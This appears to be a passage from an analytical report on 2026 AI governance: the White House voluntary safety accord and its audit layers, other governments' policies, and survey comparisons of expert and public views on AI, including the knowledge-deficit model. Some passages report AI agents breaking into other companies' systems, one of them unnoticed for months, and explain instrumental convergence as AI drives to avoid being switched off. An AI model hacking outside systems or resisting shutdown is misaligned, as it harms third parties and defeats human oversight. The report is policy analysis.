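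Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits. The original text contained no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on some dates with the task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The dates below come from Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

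| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems | Plan by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix problems | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
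| Board committee | Oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

None of the layers limits how capable a model may become or how fast a company may advance, although Amodei and Pachocki had asked for such limits that same month and in November. The companies write the minimum standards themselves and hire their own auditors, who have no deadline.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but the accord sets no consequences for breaches (MercoPress, *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord*, 2026). Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety".

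The accord still has some value because its promises now have deadlines. If a company publicly promises to hire an auditor by December 31 and doesn't, it can be caught, which was impossible while the promises were undated. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. But *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented the accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. If the administration sees voluntary promises as a substitute for law, meeting the deadlines could make legislation less likely.

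Politics probably influenced the timing of the signing, which came five weeks before the midterm elections and after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from earlier that month in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. At the signing, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, despite local opposition.

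On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. He had told the United Nations that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". In American government documents, "super intelligence" may now refer to anything from a tax chatbot to a machine far more capable than any person, so many uses of the term will not be evidence that officials take superintelligence seriously.

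### China, Europe and the United Nations

China has used stronger language than Trump about loss of control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that people could lose control of advanced AI. Because the journal speaks for the party, the essay is better evidence of official thinking than an anonymous survey, but it is not binding. Legislation has moved slowly. Hatz and colleagues noted that China had put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, and three years later the government was still planning one.

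The European Union has gone furthest in regulating AI by law. Its parliament approved the AI Act in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that companies hope to develop into AGI. These rules are binding, unlike the White House accord. But the companies that signed the accord are all American, so the Commission can influence them mainly through their access to the European market.

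Governments have also disagreed openly about whether to act together. At the United Nations in September, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted all countries to follow the same principles and standards. Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected regulating AI before it causes harm, according to MercoPress. Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safety. IST's respondents had rated international coordination the least effective of the options for reducing catastrophic risk, and little at the meeting contradicted that view.

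### Why officials who see high risk have done little

Part of the gap between judgment and action may be a disagreement between the people who answered IST's survey and those with the final say, rather than one group ignoring its own judgment. Some respondents had already left government, and the serving officials among them answered in confidence. The president, who decides whether to sign an order, was calling the danger a hoax two months after the survey closed.

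Respondents also doubted that the government could act well. When IST asked about the largest gaps in defending against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks. In the written answers, one respondent said, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Many complained that senior officials lacked technical expertise and relied on what companies told them, and that the government had no procedure for turning a warning sign into a decision.

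Such doubts can discourage action, because an official who expects a new rule to fail has little reason to spend years fighting for it. This link is a reasonable guess, but IST did not ask respondents why the government had done so little.

Congress acts slowly even when its members are alarmed. After the July incidents, a House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. Neither step changed what OpenAI could do. In November the Democrats won both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress.

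Slow procedure can explain why the United States has no AI law, but the government can act quickly with powers it already has. It blocked Anthropic's models within days, faster than most companies could have prepared for, when officials saw an urgent threat and no strong reason to hold back.

Competing aims explain some of the rest. The May order shrank after industry leaders objected. Trump, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. The practitioners also ranked adversaries' use of AI to erode American technological superiority among the top three military risks, and 54% thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely. An official who fears both losing control of AGI and losing the race to build it will see slowing down as reducing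 the first danger but increasing the second.

Nuclear weapons are a case where the aims don't compete. In IST's survey, 96% of respondents said that only humans should decide to use them, and no company's plans depend on letting AI decide. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language barring AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well.

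## How large the gap between experts and the public is

Wording alone can shift survey answers a lot, so the best measure of the gap between AI experts and the public comes from the few studies that asked both groups the same or nearly the same question. The experts were nearly always more hopeful, mainly because they expected far greater benefits from AI. The two groups differed less about its harms. Most of these questions were about AI in general, not AGI.

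### Pew's two surveys

The fullest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from people living in the United States who had spoken or published at any of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These included trade shows, the main research meetings and conferences on AI ethics, which AI Impacts' list of venues left out. Pew defined "expert" broadly, and 40% of the experts it surveyed were students.

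Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Only 15% of experts were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

About a third of the public (35%) expected a negative effect, another third expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 16% were not sure. Among experts, those shares were 15%, 23% and 6%. The share of optimists was about 40 percentage points lower among the public than among experts, but the share of pessimists was only 20 points higher. The share with mixed views or no view was also 20 points higher among the public.

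| Pew's question | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 74% | 17% | 57 |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% | 52 |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| AI will have a positive effect on the country | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% | 31 |
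| AI is extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans | 20% | 35% | 15 |
| AI will have a negative effect on elections | 61% | 50% | 11 |
| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% | 4 |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The first four rows, on benefits, show larger differences than any row on harms. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about elections and slightly more worried about inaccurate information.

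Jobs are the main exception. Experts were much less worried than the public about job losses, even though they were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and also more likely to expect fewer for lawyers. Only 39% of experts expected fewer jobs overall, compared with 64% of the public. Many experts seem to think the economy will replace the jobs it loses.

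The question about major harm to humans comes closest to the subject of AGI. The 15-point difference in the table counts only people who thought such harm very likely. The difference was 28 points for those who thought it unlikely, with 46% of experts and 18% of the public giving that answer. Many members of the public fell somewhere in between.

About six in ten adults and 56% of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Excluding people who weren't sure, the share was about seven in ten in each group.

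Pew has surveyed the public again since 2024, but without a matching sample of experts. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, almost the same as two years earlier. In another survey that February, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 40% a negative one, according to Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026). The negative share was five points higher than in 2024, but the 2024 question was about the United States over 20 years, so the change in wording may account for some of the increase.

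The evidence on the public's views is fairly strong. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American surveys. The share of positive answers depended on the wording, and many people chose a middle option when they had one, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five. The experts' answers are now two years old. They predate the AI agents' break-ins of 2026, the warnings from inside the companies and a great deal of technical progress, and it is hard to guess how those events have affected the 56%.

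### Agreement on harms, and its limits

British evidence shows a similar pattern. In their 2024 survey of AI researchers, O'Donovan and colleagues reused some questions from 2023 surveys of the British public, including one by the Office for National Statistics. They report that 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Only 9% of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public.

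The widest gap was on a question that listed ways AI could improve people's lives. Thirty-six percent of the public, but under 1% of researchers, chose the statement that AI could not have a positive impact. More of the public chose this statement than thought the risks outweighed the benefits, which suggests that some expected AI to have little effect, good or bad.

Both groups also chose from a list of possible harms, and their top three were the same: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while researchers ranked reduced social interaction fourth. The two groups could rank the harms this similarly even if one thought all of them were much less likely.

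Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) looked at how people combine the two judgments, in *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts*. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, compared them with a public sample, and used a statistical method that sorts people into profiles by the pattern of their answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Profile | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
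| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common type of scientist saw AI as both very risky and very beneficial, and only about a fifth fit the stereotype of the carefree technologist. When the profiles are added up, about six in ten scientists saw high benefits, compared with a quarter of the public, but about half of each group saw high risks. These totals assume that "positive" means high benefits with low risks and "sceptical" means the reverse, as the labels suggest.

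Two other studies found that experts also saw less danger than the public did. For *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI researchers to rate 71 scenarios, on subjects from health care to warfare. The academics thought the scenarios more likely to happen, more useful and less risky. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, American voters rated 18 kinds of AI risk as more likely and more serious than experts did.

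Together, these findings suggest that experts see somewhat less risk than the public and much more benefit. The difference over benefits probably also matters more to people's overall opinions. Brauner and colleagues found that, in overall opinions of a scenario, risks had about half as much weight as benefits among the public and about a third as much as benefits among academics.

### Whether the groups expect the same progress

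*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. It found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

In both groups, however, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Much of the groups' disagreement about unemployment may therefore come from different expectations about what AI will be able to do, rather than about how those abilities would affect jobs.

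But not every group of experts differs this much from the public. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and his colleagues put the same forecasting questions to 52 specialists in the AI industry and AI policy, 69 economists, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 401 members of the public. *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that the groups had broadly similar views of how likely slow, moderate or rapid progress was by 2030. The AI specialists and the public both leaned slightly towards rapid progress, while the superforecasters leaned towards slow. However, the AI specialists expected AI to raise productivity and economic growth more than the other groups did.

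Anthropic's staff work daily with some of the most advanced models and chose to join a company that expects AI to transform the world. Their answers show how much staff at one leading company differ from the public, but are weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

### How much of the gap comes from who the experts are

Two groups can differ simply because they contain different mixes of people, which researchers call a composition effect. If men like a policy more than women do, and most diplomats are men, diplomats will then tend to favour the policy more than the public does, even if their job has no effect on their views.

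In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer (2022) analysed 12 waves of American opinion surveys, spread over 43 years, that had questioned both leaders and the public. Many of the gaps between them on foreign policy came from basic differences in who the leaders were, rather than from their expertise. He also pooled 162 comparisons from experiments that had tested the same treatment on both political elites and ordinary citizens. The two groups responded more alike than political scientists tend to assume.

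The same effect may well apply to AI experts. Of the experts Pew surveyed, 74% were men and 21% were women. Sixty-three percent of the men expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women.

If the experts had been half men and half women, 49.5% of them would have been optimists, the average of 63% for men and 36% for women. The gap with the public would then have been 32.5 points instead of 39, so about five sixths of it would have remained.

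The public's answers can also be reweighted to match the experts' mix of people. Pew published those answers by sex, age and ethnicity, so this can be done roughly for each characteristic. The table gives the share who expected a positive effect on the country.

| Comparison | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| Experts reweighted to half men, half women | 49.5% | 17% | 32.5 |
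| Men only | 63% | 22% | 41 |
| Women only | 36% | 12% | 24 |
| Public reweighted to the experts' mix of men and women | 56% | 20% | 36 |
| Public reweighted to the experts' mix of ages | 56% | 18% | 38 |
| Public reweighted to the experts' ethnic mix | 56% | 24% | 32 |

The public's figure varies most by ethnicity. Half of the experts were Asian, and Asian adults were the most hopeful of the groups Pew reported separately, with 31% expecting a positive effect. That figure covers only Asian adults who speak English.

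Together, the three adjustments would raise the public's figure to about 28%, leaving a gap of 28 points, or about 70% of the original. This sum is crude because it may count some people twice, such as young Asian men. The gap in the share who are more concerned than excited depends even less on sex. With equal numbers of men and women, 17.5% of experts would be more concerned, against 51% of the public, and more than nine tenths of that gap would remain.

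Male and female experts were 27 points apart on whether AI would be good for the country, slightly more than the 24 points between female experts and women in the general public. The gap between experts and the public would have been much smaller if the survey had included only female experts.

Education could explain more of the gap, since 86 percent of the experts had a postgraduate degree. This can't be tested from Pew's report, which doesn't break down the public's answers by education. To match the reweighted experts, about half of Americans with postgraduate degrees would have to be optimistic about AI's effect on the country. That is three times the national figure and far higher than in any group Pew did report, so education is unlikely to close the gap by itself.

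It is also unclear which differences between experts and the public should count as composition. Adjusting for sex is reasonable because a person's sex is not a result of studying AI. Zhang and Dafoe found that people with technical training are much more likely than others to support developing AI, so adjusting for that training would probably shrink the gap a good deal. But it would also remove part of what makes someone an expert.

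So Kertzer's result applies only partly here. Differences between experts and the public in the traits that Pew reported explain a minority of the gap, perhaps a sixth to three tenths. The rest could come from what experts know, what they stand to gain, or people who like AI being more likely to make a career of it.

### Other faults in the comparisons

Only 12% of the experts Pew tried to reach completed its survey. The first 600 invitations drew so few responses that Pew rewrote the email to make the subject sound more interesting and offered a $25 gift card. Experts who didn't respond may well have been less enthusiastic about AI than those who did.

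The low response rate could easily have inflated the gap by several points, but it is very unlikely to have created it. If 56% of the 12% of experts who answered were optimistic, the figure for all the experts would match the public's 17% only if about 12% of those who didn't reply were optimistic. That would make the experts who didn't reply less optimistic about AI than the public.

Nonresponse is also a problem in Pew's survey of the public. The overall response rate was just 3%, counting everyone who declined to join the panel or later dropped out. Pew can partly correct for this by weighting the public's answers to match the census, which it couldn't do for the experts.

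Members of the public are also more likely than experts to say they don't know, which can create or hide a gap between the two groups. O'Donovan and colleagues asked whether AI companies should need creators' explicit permission to train models on their work. 47% of university researchers and 43% of industry researchers said yes, compared with 37% of the British public. But a quarter of the public didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. The gap mostly disappears among people who gave an opinion, with about half of each group wanting explicit permission.

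On Pew's question about control, by contrast, the gap between experts and the public widens when people who were unsure are left out. Fifty-seven percent of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but 26% of the public were unsure, against 4% of experts. Among those with a view, about three quarters of the public wanted more control, compared with about six in ten experts.

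Another weakness of the British comparison is that O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed researchers in 92 countries in 2024 and compared them with people in Britain in 2023. They found that researchers based in Britain didn't give markedly different answers, which deals fairly well with the difference in countries but not with the difference in years.

Finally, the same words can mean different things to experts and the public. Pew asked about "major harm to humans" without saying what would qualify. An engineer might think of a failed medical system, and someone else of killer robots. Pew's director of science and society research, Eileen Yam, told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that a notable share of the public's written answers about AI's risks mentioned *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If the two groups pictured different events, the gap between their percentages partly reflects that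 difference, as well as how dangerous they think AI is.

### The missing comparison with officials

None of these studies reports separate results for political elites. Karger's team questioned 25 AI policy specialists but combined their answers with those of the industry specialists. The large surveys of local officials and national security practitioners each covered only one of those groups.

The closest available figures for officials, the public and experts are not directly comparable because the surveys asked about different periods. In 2023, 55% of the local elected officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be bad. A year later, 35% of the public and 15% of the experts surveyed by Pew expected a negative effect over the next 20 years. This difference doesn't establish that officials are further from the experts than the public is. Someone who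 expects useful tools in the 2030s and a disaster in the 2070s could give a hopeful answer to Pew and a gloomy one to Hatz and colleagues.

Asking legislators Pew's question about the next 20 years would be simple, and useful whatever the result. If their views resemble the public's, experts will have to persuade them of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. If their views resemble the experts', they may not realize how little good most of their voters expect from AI.

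## Does knowledge explain the difference?

Sex, age and ethnicity explain at most about three tenths of the gap Pew found between AI experts and the public. An obvious explanation for the rest is that experts understand AI and most other people don't. Scholars of science and society call this the knowledge-deficit model, and many of them reject it as an account of why people mistrust new technology. Applied to AI, it has two premises and a conclusion:

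1. AI experts know more about AI than the public does.
2. People who know more about AI fear it less.
3. Therefore, teaching the public about AI would bring its fears closer to those of the experts.

Many AI researchers seem to accept at least the first premise. In the University College London (UCL) survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5.4% of researchers said their greatest worry was other people misunderstanding AI, a larger share than named existential risk. Researchers in universities, companies and government were about equally likely to agree that most people don't understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Company researchers were more likely than the others to think the public worries too much.

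### What the experts know

The first premise is true if knowing about AI means knowing how to build it, but much less certain if it means knowing the arguments about how AI could cause a catastrophe. Field asked AI experts to rate their familiarity with eight terms, four from machine learning courses and four from AI safety research. The table covers six of them.

| Term | Meaning | Experts who had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
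|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A basic method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A way of modelling variables that depend on their neighbours | 41% |
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | How people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same intermediate goals, whatever their final goals are | 63% |
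| Coherent extrapolated volition | Building AI to do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Instrumental convergence is central to the case for worrying about AGI. A system that runs a railway and a system that trades shares have different goals, but neither can achieve its goal if somebody switches it off. Both therefore have a reason to avoid being switched off, even though nobody told them to.

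Among the experts in Field's study, 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and about another 16% knew a little about it. The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it.

People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to the idea of instrumental convergence. At least one in seven experts must therefore have accepted something like the idea while barely recognising the term. The four safety terms also come from one school of thought, so an expert well read on algorithmic discrimination, or on AI and war, could have scored badly.

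Even so, the survey makes it hard to treat AI experts as experts on AI risk. A third of those surveyed had, at most, heard of the alignment problem by name. Field didn't survey the public, so it is unclear how much better the experts would have done than ordinary people.

### Whether people who know more are less afraid

Field's experts who knew more about safety research were more concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% thought people could always just turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the others. Those who knew instrumental convergence were also less likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals (29% compared with 41%).

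The survey's best-known finding is that 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the body of the paper gives 77%). Agreeing with such a mild statement doesn't imply alarm. Since 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, at least a fifth of the experts agreed with both statements.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research, and that people who want to persuade sceptics should start by explaining its basic concepts. This is the knowledge-deficit model applied to calm experts instead of a frightened public, and it needs the same scrutiny.

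Familiarity was only weakly linked to concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. A rough calculation from Field's published averages suggests that being a safety researcher accounted for more than three times as much. But the sample contained at most ten safety researchers, and most of them came from the fellowship programme that paid for the survey.

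It is also unclear whether the knowledge or the worry came first. One student might learn about instrumental convergence, find it convincing and start to worry. Another might already be worried, apply for a safety fellowship for that reason, and learn the vocabulary there. Both would answer Field's survey the same way. The sample has so few safety researchers that a handful of people like the second student could produce much of the correlation.

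The best evidence about ordinary people comes from marketing research. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured what people knew about AI with multiple-choice tests, whereas earlier researchers had mostly asked people how much they thought they knew. In one study, 1,000 people recruited online took a 17-question test that two chatbots had written. People with lower scores were more afraid of AI's impact on humanity, as the second premise predicts.

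But the statistics that Tully and colleagues report imply that test scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear. A researcher with a doctorate in machine learning knows far more than such a test can measure, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect among such researchers. But it suggests that a short public course on how AI works would do little to calm people.

Tully and colleagues found in several studies that people who were more afraid of AI were also keener to use it. Undergraduates who scored lower were more willing to let a chatbot help with their essays and poems. In a sample of 401 American online workers, those with lower scores reported using AI tools more often in the previous six months. Most people expect the reverse. When the team asked 36 senior executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose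 those who knew more about AI.

Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to awe. Someone who doesn't know how AI works may think that a program that predicts which jokes people will find funny must have a sense of humour, which seems magical. Someone who knows that the program is matching patterns finds it less impressive. The team tested this explanation by varying the task, and found that people who knew more about AI were the ones who preferred to use it for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities.

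Of the seven studies, the comparison of 27 countries provides weaker evidence than the others. It measured national knowledge of AI partly by the number of people with AI-related job titles and the amount of online coding activity, which reflect a country's specialists more than its ordinary citizens. The studies of individuals don't have this problem, and the team registered its plans for all of them in advance.

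If these results hold, teaching people how AI works would make them slightly less afraid and somewhat less eager to use it for creative or personal tasks. It would not make them resemble Pew's experts, who were less worried and much more enthusiastic than the public.

### What happened when people were taught

To find out how learning affects a person's views, researchers have to question people before and after teaching them, because comparing people who know different amounts can't establish this.

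Field gave each expert one of four short readings and asked about their beliefs before and after. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to distinguish from chance, and the warnings raised it little more than the news article did. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The experts may also have seen such arguments before and already made up their minds about them.

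A larger change followed a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed the subject for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

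About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates. About half worked outside universities, and 15% were retired. Nearly half said they had already heard a great deal about the arguments or were experts on them.

Everyone chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54 of the 89) didn't change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Those who had known least moved most:

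| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

(The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all.)

An hour of teaching made newcomers more afraid, whereas the knowledge-deficit model predicts that they would become calmer. They also became more confident in their answers, by nearly one point on a five-point scale. Before the event, people who had heard a lot about the arguments gave similar estimates to people who had heard little.

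The study has several weaknesses. It had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and it did not survey the audience again weeks later. Soares and Kestin ran the study themselves, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If those who found the argument unconvincing were more likely to leave early, the measured average change would be too large. The apparent fall among experts comes from two people.

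The choice of speaker matters more for the deficit model than these problems do. Soares thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and newcomers moved towards that view. If Arvind Narayanan had spent an hour explaining why AI is a normal technology, newcomers might well have moved the other way. People who know little about a subject have few arguments to set against what they hear. The third step of the deficit model therefore depends on what the public would be taught and by whom, which the model doesn't specify.

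The sociologist Brian Wynne makes a more general criticism of the model in *Misunderstood misunderstanding*. He studied how sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, responded to scientific advice after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster led the authorities to restrict their farming. He starts from the premise that people's acceptance of scientific advice depends mainly on how much they trust the institutions and experts who give it. He argues that this trust depends on their relationships with those institutions and their sense of who they are.

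On this account, a farmer who rejects a scientist's advice may fully understand it. Likewise, someone who doubts an AI company's claim that its product is safe may know all the relevant facts about AI, but distrust the company because it profits from being believed. Explaining how neural networks work would not resolve that doubt.

Wynne's case is a limited guide to AGI. The farmers had their livelihoods at stake and official instructions to follow, while most people have received no instructions about AGI and have fewer chances to test what experts tell them. His argument is mainly a reason not to treat every disagreement with experts as a sign of ignorance, and it doesn't show that knowledge never matters.

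### The certainty trough

The deficit model assumes that people's confidence in a technology rises steadily as they learn more about it. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie called this an oversimplification. After years of studying how people judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles, he proposed a curve with three positions.

Doubt about a technology is high among the people closest to it, lower among those further away and high again among those furthest away, a pattern MacKenzie called a trough. The people who make and test the technology have many doubts because they have seen it fail and know which results depend on guesswork. People who use it, pay for it or have committed their institution to it, but don't produce the knowledge themselves, receive the results without the doubts and have reasons to want the results to be true. The people furthest away have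 no stake in the technology, favour a rival to it or distrust the institutions behind it, and they also have many doubts.

Missile accuracy shows why the people who build a technology might doubt it. An article in The New York Review of Books, based on interviews with scientists and former officials, describes a problem called bias, the distance between the centre of a cluster of missiles and the centre of their target. Ten missiles could land close together and all miss by half a mile. The article argues that because of bias, nobody can be certain that missiles will be as accurate as officials predict. An engineer who has worked on the problem knows this, but a general who reads a single accuracy figure in a briefing may not. A critic of nuclear weapons may distrust any figure the air force supplies.

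Harry Collins, another sociologist of science, described the first part of the curve with the phrase "distance lends enchantment". A scientific finding looks more certain to people who didn't see the messy work behind it. But Collins's phrase implies that certainty keeps rising with distance, so the public should be the most impressed by AI, whereas MacKenzie's trough implies that the public should be sceptical.

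The curve also describes doubts about whether a technology works, not whether it is dangerous. With missiles the two seldom conflict, because a critic can call them both unreliable and immoral. With AGI they can. A researcher who doubts that anyone can build AGI has less reason to fear that it will kill people, while an engineer who is sure it will work may be terrified. The trough can help explain who believes the companies' predictions, but a group's place on the curve doesn't directly show how afraid the group is.

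### Whether the AI groups fit the curve

The groups are easy to place on the line. Researchers make the technology, so they belong at the start. Officials and investors depend on what others tell them, and many are committed to AI's success, so they belong in the dip. Members of the public who neither build nor fund AI belong at the far end.

Some of the evidence fits the idea that knowledge explains the difference. Only 27% of the experts in Field's study agreed that existing methods could produce AGI. The national security practitioners surveyed in 2026 expected AGI to arrive much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's mixed panel of experts did, and they complained that senior officials relied on what companies told them. In the UCL team's comparison, the British public was far more likely than researchers to think AI could not improve people's lives.

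The people closest to the most advanced models do not fit the pattern. Anthropic's staff were far more likely than the public to expect AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If makers doubt the most, they should have been among the least confident. They are probably committed sponsors as well as makers, because they chose the company and many presumably own part of it. But a theory that lets researchers reclassify people after seeing their answers can fit any result.

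Myanna Lahsen had already found this problem in climate science. For a 2005 study, she interviewed and observed scientists who build computer models of the global climate and atmospheric scientists who work with them. She found it hard to separate the makers of the models from the users, partly because people at many places contribute to a single model. She also disputed the idea, which she found in MacKenzie's account, that makers are the best judges of how accurate their work is. Climate modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot the faults in their own models.

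Both of her objections apply to AI. Engineers at an AI company build the models, use them every day to write code, and depend on their commercial success. They can also miss the models' faults, as Anthropic did when it overlooked one of its agents' break-ins for months. Lahsen's study describes one field, and she calls for a more complicated account of how doubt is distributed, not for abandoning the subject. But if she is right, a researcher's doubts about AGI don't automatically deserve more weight than an outsider's.

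O'Donovan and colleagues nevertheless say their survey supports the idea that "distance lends enchantment" in AI, because the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain about it. Their main evidence is that researchers' opinions varied much more widely than public debate had suggested.

The range of opinions in a group is a poor measure of how uncertain its members are. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree almost completely about the risk of catastrophe, yet neither seems to be in much doubt. A survey of a thousand people like them would find very diverse opinions but little uncertainty. Conversely, a thousand people who could say only that the risk was somewhere between 1% and 50% would appear to agree, though all of them were uncertain. Much of the diversity in the UCL survey also came from its open question about people's greatest worry, which would draw a wide range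 of answers from almost any group.

Testing the idea would require asking people at several distances from the technology the same question, and how sure they were of their answer. The UCL survey covered only researchers, and compared their views with the public's on risks, benefits and rules, but not on certainty. It also did not include the committed sponsors in the middle of MacKenzie's curve, who should be the most certain.

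Its comparison of university and company researchers comes closest to such a test. Hype was the greatest worry for 7% of company researchers and 4% of university researchers. This fits the theory if company researchers are closer to the technology, since people who know a product's limits may be more irritated by exaggeration. But both figures are small, and it is unclear which company researchers worked on advanced models.

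In Bao, Calice and Brossard's profiles, the public was more often ambiguous about AI than scientists were. Scientists more often saw both high risks and high benefits, which is a definite view. This counts against the simpler claim that people grow more certain with distance, but it doesn't refute MacKenzie's trough, since an outsider at the far end of his curve could well be uncertain.

### Whether policymakers believe in AGI more than researchers do

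The enchanted middle of the curve has a well-known counterpart in arguments about AI policy. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, published by Tech Policy Press in March 2025, accused policymakers of accepting AI companies' promises that most researchers doubted. The article warned that a government that makes AGI its goal may put off problems it could tackle now, such as climate change, in the hope that AGI will solve them later.

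Salvaggio's evidence about researchers was the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence survey that found widespread doubt about scaling. But the survey question was about a method, not a date, so a researcher could expect scaling to fail and still expect a new idea to produce AGI within three years. The survey therefore did not fully support Salvaggio's headline, even in 2025.

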